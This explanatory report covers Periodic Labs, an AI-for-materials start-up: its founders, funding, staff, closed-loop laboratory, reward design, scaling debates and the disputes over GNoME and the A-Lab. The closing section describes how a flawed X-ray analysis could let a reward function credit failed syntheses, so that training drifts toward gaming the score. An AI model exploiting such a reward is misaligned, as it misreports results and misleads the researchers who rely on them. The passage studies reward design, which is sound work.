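# Periodic Labs: building AI scientists with autonomous laboratories

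## The company: founders, money, staff and aims

Periodic Labs, based in Menlo Park, California, builds AI systems for research in physics and chemistry, along with the automated laboratories where those systems test their ideas. The company calls these systems "AI scientists", meaning that they propose hypotheses, have experiments or simulations run, and learn from the results. Its best-known goal is a better superconductor. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who ran a materials research group at Google DeepMind, founded the company in 2025.

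Such a system starts from a language model, a neural network trained on trillions of words to predict the next piece of text, which can then answer questions, write code and operate software. Developers refine the model with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's outputs and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. For ChatGPT, people compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer and scored outputs accordingly. Fedus and Cubuk want the scores to come from measurements on real samples.

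In an autonomous laboratory, machines carry out experiments and software helps choose the next one. Periodic's first laboratory does powder synthesis, an old and cheap way of making solids. A chemist, or in this case a robot, mixes powdered ingredients and heats them in a furnace until they react. For instance, yttrium oxide, barium carbonate and copper oxide react at around 900 °C and, after cooling in oxygen, form the well-known superconductor YBCO. The work doesn't take much dexterity, and Cubuk has compared it to that of the coffee-making robots in airports, according to *Periodic Labs* (Maini, 2026), a company profile for the investment research publisher Contrary Research.

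A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a certain temperature, called its critical temperature. Physicists give that temperature in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero. Water freezes at about 273 K, and an ordinary room is near 295 K. Mercury, the first superconductor discovered, superconducts only below about 4 K. YBCO works up to about 92 K, so it can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 K. A material that superconducted at room temperature would need no cooling, but nobody has made one that works at ordinary pressure.

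### The founders

Both founders trained as physicists. Fedus grew up in rural Maine and studied physics at MIT, where he worked on a detector for dark matter. That work led him to machine learning, because he had to infer a particle's direction and energy from raw readings. He faced the same kind of problem as a graduate student in San Diego, when he reconstructed particle tracks for CERN. These details come from 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese article about a long podcast interview with him. He came to Google in 2016 as an intern and used image-recognition networks to study how yeast cells divide. He then joined Google Brain, the company's main AI research group at the time, and earned a doctorate in computer science at the Mila institute in Montreal.

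At Google Brain, Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer developed the Switch Transformer, published in 2021. It splits parts of a language model into many "experts" and sends each piece of text to only one of them, so the model can grow very large without a matching rise in the computation needed for each word. They used this design to build models with more than a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Fedus moved to OpenAI in 2022 and helped create ChatGPT. In October 2024 he succeeded Zoph as head of post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He left in March 2025 to start a company.

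Cubuk, whose background is in materials research, studied physics and engineering at Swarthmore College and earned a doctorate in applied physics at Harvard. He expected to stay in academia, but watching professors spend their time on grant proposals put him off, he told Physics Today in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026). A college friend working at Google said he was doing more theoretical physics there than he could at a university. Cubuk took a one-year residency at Google Brain, got a permanent post in 2018, and was leading 22 people by the end of his eight years at the company. He worked on glasses, battery materials and other solids, as well as image-recognition methods that were more obviously useful to Google. He is an author of GNoME, the DeepMind project that predicted a very large number of new crystals in 2023.

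Fedus and Cubuk had known each other for nearly a decade. According to Maini, Cubuk said that when they caught up occasionally, they often ended up discussing quantum mechanics and superconductivity, though neither expected to work on physics with the other. In one of these conversations, about GNoME, Fedus noticed that the system chose its own training examples as it went along but didn't use language models. Both men thought the two techniques should be combined.

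Cubuk gave up his own research group and access to Google's computers largely for organisational reasons. Solid-state physics depends on experiments, he told Physics Today, and "it was proving difficult to build a lab in a big software company". He added that physicists and language-model researchers seldom work together, while his plan required them to. His experience at one company does not show whether a large AI company that really wanted a laboratory could build one.

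### The money

Periodic Labs' first investor was Felicis, a venture capital firm. Peter Deng, a partner there, had worked with Fedus at OpenAI. Deng recounts in *Building a New Way to Do Science* that the two went for a walk in San Francisco right after Fedus left OpenAI, and that Deng agreed on the spot to write the first cheque. They had to put off signing because the company did not yet have a name or legally exist.

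Periodic Labs operated in secret until 30 September 2025, when it announced a $300 million seed round, normally the smallest and earliest stage of a start-up's funding. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the round, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised the company. Felicis, DST Global, Nvidia and Accel also invested, and Jeff Bezos, Eric Schmidt, the Google scientist Jeff Dean and the start-up investor Elad Gil put in their own money.

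Accounts differ on who led the seed round. *Seed funding round for Periodic Labs raising $300M in September 2025*, a page in StartupIntros' funding database, credits Deng. But Felicis' portfolio page, *Periodic Labs*, claims only the "very first seed check", and Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, wrote in *Investing in Periodic Labs* (2025) that his firm led the round. The most likely explanation is that people have confused two roles. Felicis committed first, in the spring, and a16z led the far larger round that the company announced in the autumn.

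The reported valuations are also consistent once the new investment is accounted for. *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) cited an earlier Bloomberg report that investors would value the company at $1 billion before their investment. Adding the $300 million gives $1.3 billion, the figure in Maini's profile. Three weeks before the announcement, *CuspAI raises $100 million in new venture capital funding AI for chemistry* (Fortune, 2025) had put the round at $200 million and the valuation at $1 billion, so either the round later grew or the early reports covered only part of it. Bloomberg's sources also said that OpenAI, which Fedus had just left, had considered investing.

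Talk of a second funding round began within six months. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported early discussions about raising at least hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of about $7 billion, as Smith (2026) relayed in *AI Science Startup Periodic Labs in Talks for $7B Valuation Round*. In May, three sources told Forbes that negotiations were well advanced on a round of $500 million or more, which a firm called AMP would lead and which would value the company at $7.5 billion. One of them said that investors had offered far more than the company was seeking and were already discussing a further round at a higher price. The headline of gentic.news' summary of the Forbes story, *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*, presents the deal as done, but the text describes only talks.

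There is no public sign that the round closed. Maini found no confirmation as of June 2026, and the profile, updated on 21 September, still lists $300 million in total funding and places the company at the seed stage. 机器之心, writing in October, mentioned only the seed round. Companies sometimes close rounds quietly, so this is weak evidence that the deal failed. Unnamed people say investors were willing to invest at a $7.5 billion valuation, but the last valuation at which investors are known to have invested is $1.3 billion.

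AMP belongs to Midha, who founded it after leaving a16z. Midha wrote the a16z announcement, interviewed the founders for a16z's podcast a day later in *Building an AI Physicist* (2025), and by May 2026 was reportedly leading the next investment with a new fund. Much of the public record on Periodic Labs also comes from investors, the company's lawyers and interviews with the founders. These are good sources for what the founders intend and who invested, but poor ones for how well the technology works, since nearly everyone involved gains if the next investor is impressed.

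Maini offers a more sober comparison with two publicly traded companies. Schrödinger, which sells physics-based simulation software to chemists, had revenue of $256 million in 2025 and a market value of $1.1 billion in June 2026. Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for drugs, had annual revenue of $66 million and a market value of $1.7 billion. Together they were worth less than half the valuation that investors were reportedly ready to give Periodic Labs. Neither company is a close match, and private investors in a young company are paying for the chance of something much larger. But Periodic Labs had not announced any discoveries, so a gap that large has to rest on expected ones.

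Other companies have raised money for the same kind of work. Lila Sciences, which runs autonomous laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials, had raised about $550 million by October 2025. Radical AI raised $55 million in July 2025. It runs robotic materials laboratories in Brooklyn and has a US Air Force contract to look for alloys that can survive hypersonic flight. Periodic is unusual among these companies in focusing on solid-state physics and on a single main problem.

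### The staff

Periodic Labs is small for its valuation. Maini's profile lists 64 employees as of September 2026, so $7.5 billion would come to more than $100 million per employee. Investors seem to be paying largely for the particular people it employs. The company hired more than 20 researchers from Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many of whom gave up large shareholdings to join, according to New York Times reporting that gentic.news repeats via Forbes. McKay's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"* names Alexandre Passos as a member of the founding team. Others had worked on the attention mechanism central to modern language models, on OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, and on MatterGen, Microsoft's model for designing inorganic materials.

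Few machine-learning researchers know solid-state physics and few physicists have trained a large model, so members of a group like this have trouble understanding each other. Midha describes weekly sessions in which the physicists teach their colleagues, and through them the models, how to reason about quantum mechanics. Cubuk told Physics Today that learning from one another in this way is one of the things he likes about the job.

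The company's scientific advisory board includes Zhi-Xun Shen, an experimentalist, and Steven Kivelson, a theorist, who both work on superconductivity at Stanford, and Mercouri Kanatzidis of Northwestern University, an expert in making new solids. These three could quickly tell the company if a promising result was an error. A fourth member, Carolyn Bertozzi, is a chemist whose Nobel Prize was for reactions that work inside living cells, a field far from making solids by heating powders in furnaces.

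The laboratory began in a makeshift space in San Francisco while the company prepared a permanent site in Menlo Park, according to ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research*, which summarises the New York Times report on the launch. The company planned for human researchers to direct the robots at first, while AI systems analysed the experiments and their results. The founders hoped the AI would gradually learn to direct similar work itself, so the "AI scientist" in the company's announcements was still a goal at launch.

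### Why a superconductor

Fedus gives practical reasons for starting with materials. Semiconductors, aircraft and energy technology all depend on them. Experiments are fairly quick, the measurements are not too noisy to be useful, and physicists already have good simulators for many kinds of solid. Superconductors also offer a single number to improve, the critical temperature. The founders cite about 135 K (−138 °C) as the best achieved at ordinary pressure. Some hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct at much higher temperatures, but only when squeezed to more than a million atmospheres, which makes them useless for power cables.

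A claim that a material superconducts at a given temperature is easy to check, at least in principle. The experimenter cools a sample while measuring its resistance and looks for the temperature at which the resistance drops to zero. Even so, in 2023 a South Korean team mistakenly announced that a compound called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature, and laboratories around the world tried for some weeks to repeat the result before concluding that it did not. Cubuk has said that Periodic's instruments would have revealed the mistake quickly because they measure a material's properties directly across a range of temperatures (TBPN Digest, *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery*, 2025). That is plausible, though other groups also found the mistake within weeks using ordinary equipment.

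Critical temperature also suits a young laboratory because it depends more on which crystal has formed than on flaws in the sample. A rough powder from a robot's furnace can still give a meaningful reading, and a simulation of a perfect crystal has some chance of predicting it. A metal's strength, by contrast, depends heavily on grain size, tiny cracks and how the metal cooled, so two samples of the same alloy can behave quite differently. Critical temperature is more sensitive in the copper-based materials that hold the high-temperature records, where a small change in oxygen content can shift it a great deal or remove superconductivity altogether.

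The founders also argue that the search for a superconductor should produce useful results even if it fails to find one. To automate the search, the company has to build machines that make materials without help, machines that identify what they have made, and models that can run physics simulations. Fedus and Cubuk consider each of these valuable on its own. One such tool is the company's first model, Periodic Neon, which reads X-ray diffraction patterns to work out which crystals a sample contains. This is a sensible way to organise a risky project, but it means the company can report steady progress for years without getting any nearer to a superconductor. Outsiders should therefore judge progress on the tools separately from progress towards a superconductor.

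Descriptions of the company's superconductivity goal vary in ambition. Deng writes of room-temperature superconductivity. The Felicis portfolio page describes a more modest aim, superconductors that work at higher temperatures than today's. Cubuk told fellow physicists in Physics Today that one of the company's goals was "to discover new superconductors". The importance of any superconductor Periodic Labs announces would depend mainly on its critical temperature. Researchers find new superconductors fairly often, but most have low critical temperatures and no obvious use. A material that beat 135 K at ordinary pressure would be a major event, and one that worked at room temperature would more than double that figure.

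### Customers and revenue

Fedus and Cubuk say they are running a business. Maini quotes them as saying that "technology and capital are intertwined", by which they mean that commercial success will pay for faster science. The company plans to sell AI assistants to engineers and researchers in industries that depend on materials, mainly semiconductors, space and defence. These people already work in a cycle of reading papers, running calculations and doing laboratory experiments, and the company offers to shorten each cycle. TBPN Digest mentions heat shields and new substrates, the base layers on which manufacturers build chips, among the products customers might want.

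Midha's example is chip cooling. A processor turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which has to escape through several layers of material before it does damage. To improve cooling, an engineer has to choose among candidate materials, simulate how heat moves through them, and test the best ones. Midha writes that in September 2025 Periodic was already helping chip manufacturers with this and was training AI agents to run simulations automatically. The announcement names no customer and gives no measure of how much the help was worth.

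The company adapts a model to a customer through mid-training, in which a language model that has already learned from general text is trained further on specialist data before the final tuning. Some of that data comes from Periodic's own simulations and furnaces, and some can come from the customer. The founders see an opportunity in the many industrial firms that hold years of experimental records and have little idea what to do with them. The founders also argue that the science and the business support each other, since data from the superconductor search improves the model that customers pay for.

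By March 2026 the company reportedly had early customers in the semiconductor industry and some revenue, which Maini notes is more than many of its peers could show. Nobody has published the amount. The company has not disclosed its prices, or whether it charges for access to a model, charges for contract research or takes a share in whatever a customer discovers. Midha puts the industries that Periodic could affect at $15 trillion of world output, but their size is a poor guide to what they would spend on an AI assistant. Maini starts from a more useful figure, the nearly $1.3 trillion a year that companies worldwide spend on research and development. Periodic is after some part of the share that goes to materials and chemistry.

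The business plan assumes that a model trained on superconductor experiments will also be good at other problems, such as magnets or chip cooling. Fedus and Cubuk call the extent of this transfer an open research question, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the June 2026 version of Maini's profile. If transfer is strong, each experiment in Menlo Park improves the product for every customer. If it is weak, the company will have to gather new data and build a separate system for each industry it enters, which is slower and much more expensive, and customers' fees will have to cover the cost of the superconductor project.

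## The founders' case: AI must run experiments to make discoveries

Fedus and Cubuk believe that an AI system cannot discover much about the physical world unless it runs experiments and learns from the results. They made this case most fully in their podcast interview with Midha at the company's launch. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* includes the transcript. They start from the observation that a model gets good at the tasks its developers train it on. Fedus says that a model that is excellent at writing code could help a cancer researcher analyse data, but it wouldn't cure cancer, because it would lack the necessary knowledge and have no practice at acquiring it.

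In the interview that 机器之心 covered, Fedus pointed out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, worked because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures. Materials scientists also have large databases of crystal structures, but they have far fewer good records of how to make those crystals and how they behave once made.

The published results are also noisy. One of Periodic's engineers collected published values of a single material property and found that they spanned many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values can reproduce the spread but cannot identify the correct one. Cubuk gives the example of formation enthalpy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, which helps show whether the compound is stable. He says the experimental values are too noisy to train a useful model, and that existing datasets on superconductors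 have a similar problem.

Some of this noise comes from instruments, and more data would average it out. Missing detail is harder to fix. Two groups can do what looks like the same experiment and get different results because their papers leave out a cooling rate or the purity of a powder. Fedus says that a phrase such as "we synthesised this material" can hide a million choices, and more papers like it won't show which of them mattered.

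Researchers also rarely publish negative results, meaning valid experiments that didn't produce the hoped-for outcome. Suppose twenty groups heat the same mixture at different temperatures, and only the group that gets a new crystal publishes. A model trained on the paper learns one temperature that works and nothing about the nineteen that don't. Cubuk adds that failures usually depend on the circumstances, since someone else might succeed with the same ingredients by doing things differently. A bare list of failures therefore wouldn't help much either.

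The last step in the argument is that discovery takes repeated attempts. Cubuk says that a person shut in a room with no way to test ideas wouldn't discover anything important, and he expects the same of a language model. Fedus imagines a superintelligent system that has surveyed all human knowledge, thrown out inconsistent claims and run its own simulations. He thinks it would still have several hypotheses that fit what it knew, and only an experiment could decide between them. In a late 2025 interview with Latitude Media, a news outlet covering the energy transition, Cubuk went further and guessed that some undiscovered law limits how well anyone can predict things unlike their training data, much as physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information.

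Nobody has found such a law, though theory has sometimes come before experiment. Physicists predicted several of the hydrogen-rich, high-pressure superconductors by calculation before anyone made them. But someone still had to make them, and the calculations relied on methods that decades of experiments had tested. The argument is therefore a strong case for experiments but a weaker one for Periodic Labs in particular, since another AI company could buy data or send its model's suggestions to a university laboratory. Periodic hopes its own laboratory will quickly give it a complete record of every attempt, including the failures.

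### The closed loop

In a closed loop, each experiment's result shapes the next experiment and the model that picks it. In Periodic's version, a language model first reads the relevant papers and textbooks. It then runs simulations, for instance to estimate whether a new arrangement of atoms would be stable and what properties it would have. It chooses a candidate and proposes a recipe that specifies the powders, their proportions and the furnace temperature. Robots mix and heat the powders, and instruments measure the resulting material.

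The result becomes part of both the text the model uses to plan the next attempt and the data used to train it further. For example, if X-rays show that half of the starting powder never reacted, the model might try a hotter furnace next time. After training on thousands of such runs, it should suggest a better temperature on the first attempt.

Experiments also test the simulations. Cubuk told Latitude Media that an experiment might yield only three numbers and still be very informative, because those numbers can confirm or refute a large set of simulations. The company uses the measurements to correct flaws in a simulator.

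The founders think this approach became possible only recently. Cubuk was still cautious about AI for materials discovery in September 2024. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, helped change his mind. He saw from it that extra computation while answering a question could improve results beyond what the training data covered. In No Priors' *AI for Atoms* (2026), a podcast interview with the Periodic investor Elad Gil, Fedus said the company could not have worked with 2022 technology because models first had to get better at correcting their own errors and using software tools.

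The language model acts partly as a coordinator, calling on specialised neural networks that Periodic designs for atoms. These networks run faster and have some of the symmetries of physics built in, such as the fact that rotating a crystal doesn't change its energy. Periodic doesn't try to build better coding models, because other companies' models already code well.

In April 2026 Fedus told No Priors that staff did some of the laboratory work alongside simple, off-the-shelf robots. Cubuk doesn't treat full automation as a goal in itself. He said in the Latitude Media interview that AI was not yet better than people at coming up with hypotheses, so scientists might supply some of them. He also said that mixing powders was already easy to automate, but working out what the furnace had produced was not. Both founders stress the cost of computing. Fedus says it can exceed the cost of the physical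 equipment, though the equipment takes a long time to arrive.

In October 2026, Fedus described in more detail how the company records its experiments. According to 机器之心, the team wants the full context of each one: the hypothesis, how it went and the result. Fedus said a set of physics simulations from twenty years ago would be almost useless by itself, because a reader wouldn't know what the researcher was trying to find out or whether the outcome was a success. The company tried having scientists wear GoPro cameras in the laboratory, which they didn't much like, then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. Even the first small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists and engineers could interpret, and they asked for help.

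### Three kinds of reward

The loop also changes what reinforcement learning rewards. A reward function built from human preferences, like early ChatGPT's, mostly captures style, form and what the user meant. It does not reliably measure whether a calculation is right or a fact is true, so early versions of ChatGPT were friendly but bad at mathematics.

Developers later added rewards for answers that a computer can check. If the question is "What is 2 + 2?", a program compares the model's answer with 4. If the task is to fix some code, a program reruns the tests that failed before and checks whether they now pass. This takes a few processors and almost no time, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems. 机器之心 credits AI's rapid progress in mathematics largely to this kind of checking, and cites the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, some with proofs that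 a computer can verify.

No program can check whether an untested compound superconducts at 150 K, so Periodic uses the measurement itself as the reward. A robot makes the sample, an instrument measures its critical temperature, and the model scores more for a higher one. This makes it possible to score answers that nobody knows in advance, but it is far slower and more expensive than running tests on code, so the model gets many fewer chances to learn. Cubuk likes this kind of reward partly because he thinks a measured critical temperature is hard for a model to fake, although physical measurements can also mislead.

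The company still has to decide which results to reward. A reward for room-temperature superconductivity alone would give zero to every material tested so far at ordinary pressure, so the model would get the same score for a near miss as for a hopeless attempt. A reward for any rise in critical temperature gives more guidance but may favour small improvements to known materials. Cubuk told Latitude Media that the choice was an empirical question and that the company could try several options. He would also value a superconductor that tolerates stronger magnetic fields, which might matter more for fusion reactors, or one that is easier to make into devices.

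### Mid-training and customers' documents

Reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it has already learned. To add knowledge, Periodic relies on mid-training, which means training a model further on new data. In an interview republished by The Cognitive Revolution, Fedus explained that AI companies adopted this method to keep chatbots up to date after their original web data was collected, before chatbots could search the web well. Periodic starts from existing models, including open ones trained on tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of words. It then trains them on crystal structures, descriptions of how chemists made particular materials, and its own results.

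A model doesn't necessarily connect these kinds of data when developers mix them, so Fedus looks for signs that adding one dataset improves performance on the others. The model's reasoning also needs work. One of the company's physicists read a model's reasoning and called it "all wrong" because it should have worked at a higher level, from symmetries. Developers then have to reward the model for reasoning that way.

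Many industrial companies instead use retrieval, in which a program searches their documents and gives the model the relevant passages. Retrieval is cheap and quick to set up, but Fedus argues that training on the documents gives the model a deeper understanding of them. The difference could matter if an engineer asks why a coating keeps failing and the answer depends on a pattern across thousands of test reports. However, he offers no measurements of the benefit, and Periodic hopes to sell this kind of training.

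Training also creates a security problem that retrieval avoids. A retrieval system can search with the permissions of the employee who is asking, so it never opens a file that the employee isn't allowed to read. A trained model has no such boundary. If its training data included documents meant only for the chief executive, any employee might be able to extract their contents. A firm could train separate models for different levels of access, but that would cost more, and the restricted models would contain less information. Fedus said the customer he had spoken to that day didn't seem to have a good solution.

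If old data are almost useless without their context, as his remark about twenty-year-old simulations suggests, much of the data that industrial firms have stored may be almost useless too. Some customers may need to run new, better-documented experiments before a model can learn much from their records.

### Would larger general models get there anyway?

Midha raised with the founders the objection that a large enough general model might eventually master physics without a laboratory, since these models have improved predictably as companies added data and computing power. Fedus and Cubuk agree that this kind of scaling still works, but they dispute what it improves, because the usual measurements use test questions that resemble the training data. In *Scaling Up Deep Learning for Computational Materials Discovery*, a conference talk from his time at Google, Cubuk (2025) had already contrasted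 these tests with science, where researchers want predictions about things unlike those they have seen.

The improvement follows a power law, a pattern that *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) traces to 2017 experiments by Hestness and colleagues on translation, language, images and speech. Error falls in proportion to N^(−a), where N is the amount of training data and the exponent a sets the rate. Cubuk replied to Midha that performance far from the training data also improves as a power law, but sometimes with an exponent so small that reaching the goal could take centuries.

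The amount of data needed to halve the error depends heavily on the exponent a. A developer has to multiply the data by 2^(1/a), which is about 10 if a is 0.3 and about 10 billion if a is 0.03. If a developer had already used 10 trillion tokens, it would need about 100 trillion in the first case, which is at least conceivable. In the second case it would need about 10^23, far more text than people have ever written.

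Cubuk said that he and Fedus had seen this effect in image-recognition models and published a paper on it, but he didn't name the paper. He may have meant *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), since both men worked on it and Cubuk helped analyse its scaling experiments. But that paper is mainly about how to enlarge and train image-recognition networks, rather than how error on unfamiliar images falls with more data.

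Independent evidence from materials science supports the general point. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), researchers removed every compound containing a chosen element, such as oxygen or hydrogen, from the training data and tested models on the removed compounds. More training data reduced the error as usual when the model represented those compounds as similar to the training data, but otherwise it helped only slightly or even made the predictions worse. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports a similar failure with images that differ greatly from the training set. Cubuk's power law, which predicts slow but steady improvement, would be too optimistic in these cases.

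Other results are more encouraging for general models. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) tested translation systems on 14 sets of text from varied subjects and styles, and performance on most of them improved at similar rates as the training data grew. But these were all translation tasks, and the step to a new family of superconductors may be much larger. According to Aionics, a materials company, Cubuk himself has said that models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data. His GNoME project made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements, even though its training data excluded them. It is therefore hard to know in advance which problems are too far from the training data for scaling to help.

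The power-law reply also covers only one way of improving a model, adding more training data of the same kind. General AI companies can also let their models reason for longer and give them better tools, and Cubuk's change of mind about o1 suggests that this helps with unfamiliar problems. His second reply to Midha is that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because nobody has done the experiments. This is harder to answer, but it gives Periodic an advantage only until a larger company builds a laboratory or pays for access to one.

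Periodic trained its X-ray model, Neon, on data from its own laboratory, and Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, on a benchmark that Periodic designed, 机器之心 reported. The result fits the founders' view that models get good at what they practise. But interpreting a measurement is a much narrower task than discovering a material, so the result is little evidence of whether a general model could choose good experiments.

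### From superconductors to magnets and fluids

The argument about distance from the training data also applies to Periodic's own models, because the business plan relies on them transferring what they learn about superconductors to other problems. At the company's launch, Fedus treated the extent of that transfer as an open question and said it might look very different for fluid mechanics than for magnetism.

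By April 2026 he had a partial answer. He told No Priors that there was some transfer between systems that quantum mechanics strongly governs, but that an accurate model of quantum objects was "not really helping much on fluid dynamics". The company had made its fastest progress where it had the most data. The limited transfer is roughly what the physics would suggest, since superconductivity and magnetism both depend on how electrons behave in a solid, while engineers usually describe a flowing liquid with equations that ignore electrons. Chip cooling, one of the company's early commercial examples, can involve both kinds of physics, because atomic structure affects how well a solid conducts heat and a liquid coolant brings in fluid mechanics.

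Fedus plans to complete the loop in one field and then repeat the process in others. Some of the company's work, such as its training software and methods for recording experiments, could carry over even where the model's knowledge does not, but a powder furnace would be little use for studying fluids. The company could measure transfer from superconductors to magnets by training one model with superconductor data and another without it, then comparing how many magnet experiments each needs to reach the same accuracy. Fedus has reported some transfer between quantum systems but gave no figures for how many experiments it saves.

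## What automated materials discovery has shown so far

Before Periodic Labs, Cubuk worked on two projects that automated parts of materials discovery, and chemists disputed the results of both. GNoME predicted new crystals by computer, and the A-Lab in Berkeley used robots to make predicted compounds. Together, the two projects attempted most of the steps in Periodic's closed loop.

### GNoME and the meaning of "stable"

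Merchant, Cubuk and colleagues described GNoME in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). In each round, software generated candidate crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimated each candidate's energy. The team then checked the most promising candidates with density functional theory, a slower and more accurate way to approximate how electrons behave in a solid. They added the results to the network's training data for the next round. The share of the network's picks that passed the check rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% by the end.

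GNoME's results are good evidence that a model improves quickly when it gets feedback on its own attempts. But the feedback came from a simulator, so they can't show that a model needs physical experiments.

The GNoME project counted a crystal as stable if its calculated energy was lower than that of any mixture of other crystals containing the same atoms. A crystal with higher energy could in principle release energy by breaking up into such a mixture. About 2.2 million new structures passed this test when compared with previously known crystals, and about 380,000 of them still passed when also compared with each other. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals by the same measure.

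The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't show how to make the material, whether the atoms would take up that arrangement in a hot furnace, or whether the result would be useful. Merchant and colleagues reported that other scientists had made 736 of the predicted structures. This suggests the calculations often identify real compounds, though those scientists worked without GNoME's help.

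Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's predictions in the journal *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three of their criteria of being new, credible and useful. Some contained promethium, a radioactive element too scarce to be practical in products. They also said GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds, not "materials", a word they reserve for compounds with some function. DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the GNoME paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that scientists had already made.

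In its reply, DeepMind defended the calculations, but Cheetham and Seshadri had mostly asked whether the results were useful. Usefulness is the more relevant standard for Periodic, which has to find compounds that someone can make and use.

Language models have shown the same gap between calculation and synthesis. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers could use to cool stacked memory and logic. All seven found new candidates that passed stability calculations, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. Only one candidate across all seven models had a plausible synthesis route. Discovered Materials is still trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

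### The A-Lab's 17 days

Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues built the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to synthesize predicted materials, the step that GNoME left out. Cubuk co-authored their paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). The team chose 58 target compounds, mainly oxides and phosphates, using stability calculations from DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database.

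For each target, models trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and what furnace temperature to use. Robots weighed, mixed and heated the powders, then ground the product and loaded it into an X-ray diffractometer. Software identified the crystals in the sample. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program used the reactions seen so far to suggest a different recipe.

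The A-Lab reportedly made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous operation. It tried 355 recipes, and 37% produced their target. Slow reactions explained most of the failures.

Even by the team's own count, 35 of the 41 successes came from recipes modelled on the published literature. The first recipes failed for 23 other targets, and the closed loop, which learned from experiments, succeeded with six of them, or about a quarter. That is a useful gain from 17 days of work, but a much weaker result than the founders' argument might suggest.

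Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues then disputed the successes themselves in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They reviewed the X-ray data for 43 products, two more than the A-Lab's headline number, and concluded that none was a new material. Some of the automated fits were poor, and some products were already known compounds. A particularly common problem was that the A-Lab had predicted a crystal with each element in its own fixed position, but the data showed no evidence of this arrangement.

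Ceder replied in a public post that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. The claim of novelty seems to have weakened since then. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) lists the A-Lab paper with a title ending in "inorganic materials" instead of the original "novel materials".

The robots' work holds up fairly well in this dispute. They weighed, mixed and heated hundreds of samples, and many of the products probably had roughly the intended composition. The weak step was identifying the resulting materials.

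### How a failed experiment could earn a reward

Cubuk argues that a reward based on a physical measurement is hard for a model to fake. A model cannot, for example, change what a diffractometer records by writing a persuasive answer. But the diffractometer records only a curve, and a person or a program still has to decide which crystals produced it. Making and measuring a material may therefore not give the "unambiguous verdict" on a hypothesis that Maini suggests it could.

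The instrument shines X-rays of a single wavelength on a powder and measures how strongly they scatter at each angle. Atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced planes, and reflections from successive planes reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between planes, θ is the angle between the beam and the planes, and n is a whole number. Each crystal therefore gives its own set of peaks, whose positions depend on the spacings and whose heights depend on which atoms are where. A powder is a collection of tiny crystals pointing in random directions, as MIT News explains, so the curve loses much of the three-dimensional information that a single large crystal would give. Analysts interpret the curve using Rietveld refinement, in which they pick likely crystals and adjust a model of the sample until the calculated curve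 fits the measured one.

Chemists already know ZnCr₂O₄ and ZnFe₂O₄, which share a structure and mix freely, with chromium and iron scattered at random over the same positions. Mixing three parts of the first with one part of the second gives Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈. A standard stability calculation puts every atom in a definite place, so it might predict a new crystal with the same formula, in which chromium and iron form a regular pattern.

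Heat favours the random version. If the mixing is completely random, it lowers the free energy, which determines the preferred arrangement at a given temperature, by this amount for each shared position:

−kT (0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56 kT

T is the temperature, and Boltzmann's constant, k, converts it into energy. At 900 °C the result is about 57 thousandths of an electronvolt per shared position, or 16 thousandths per atom averaged over the whole crystal. Unless the ordered arrangement is lower in energy by more than that, the furnace will tend to produce the known mixture.

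The ordered crystal and the random mixture both have strong peaks in the same places. The ordered crystal also has extra peaks, but they are faint. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the chromium and iron ions in this compound have 21 and 23 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. The extra peaks come from the difference between the ions, which contributes only about (2/21)², or 1%, of the intensity that a chromium ion would produce by itself. Noise can easily hide peaks that small. If a program's list of candidates includes the ordered crystal but not the random mixture, the program can find a good fit and report that the laboratory has made a new compound.

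A reward function that relied on this report would score a failure as a complete success. Training would then push the model towards more ordered versions of known mixtures, which are easy to make and almost unlimited in number, so the success rate would rise even though the laboratory discovered nothing.

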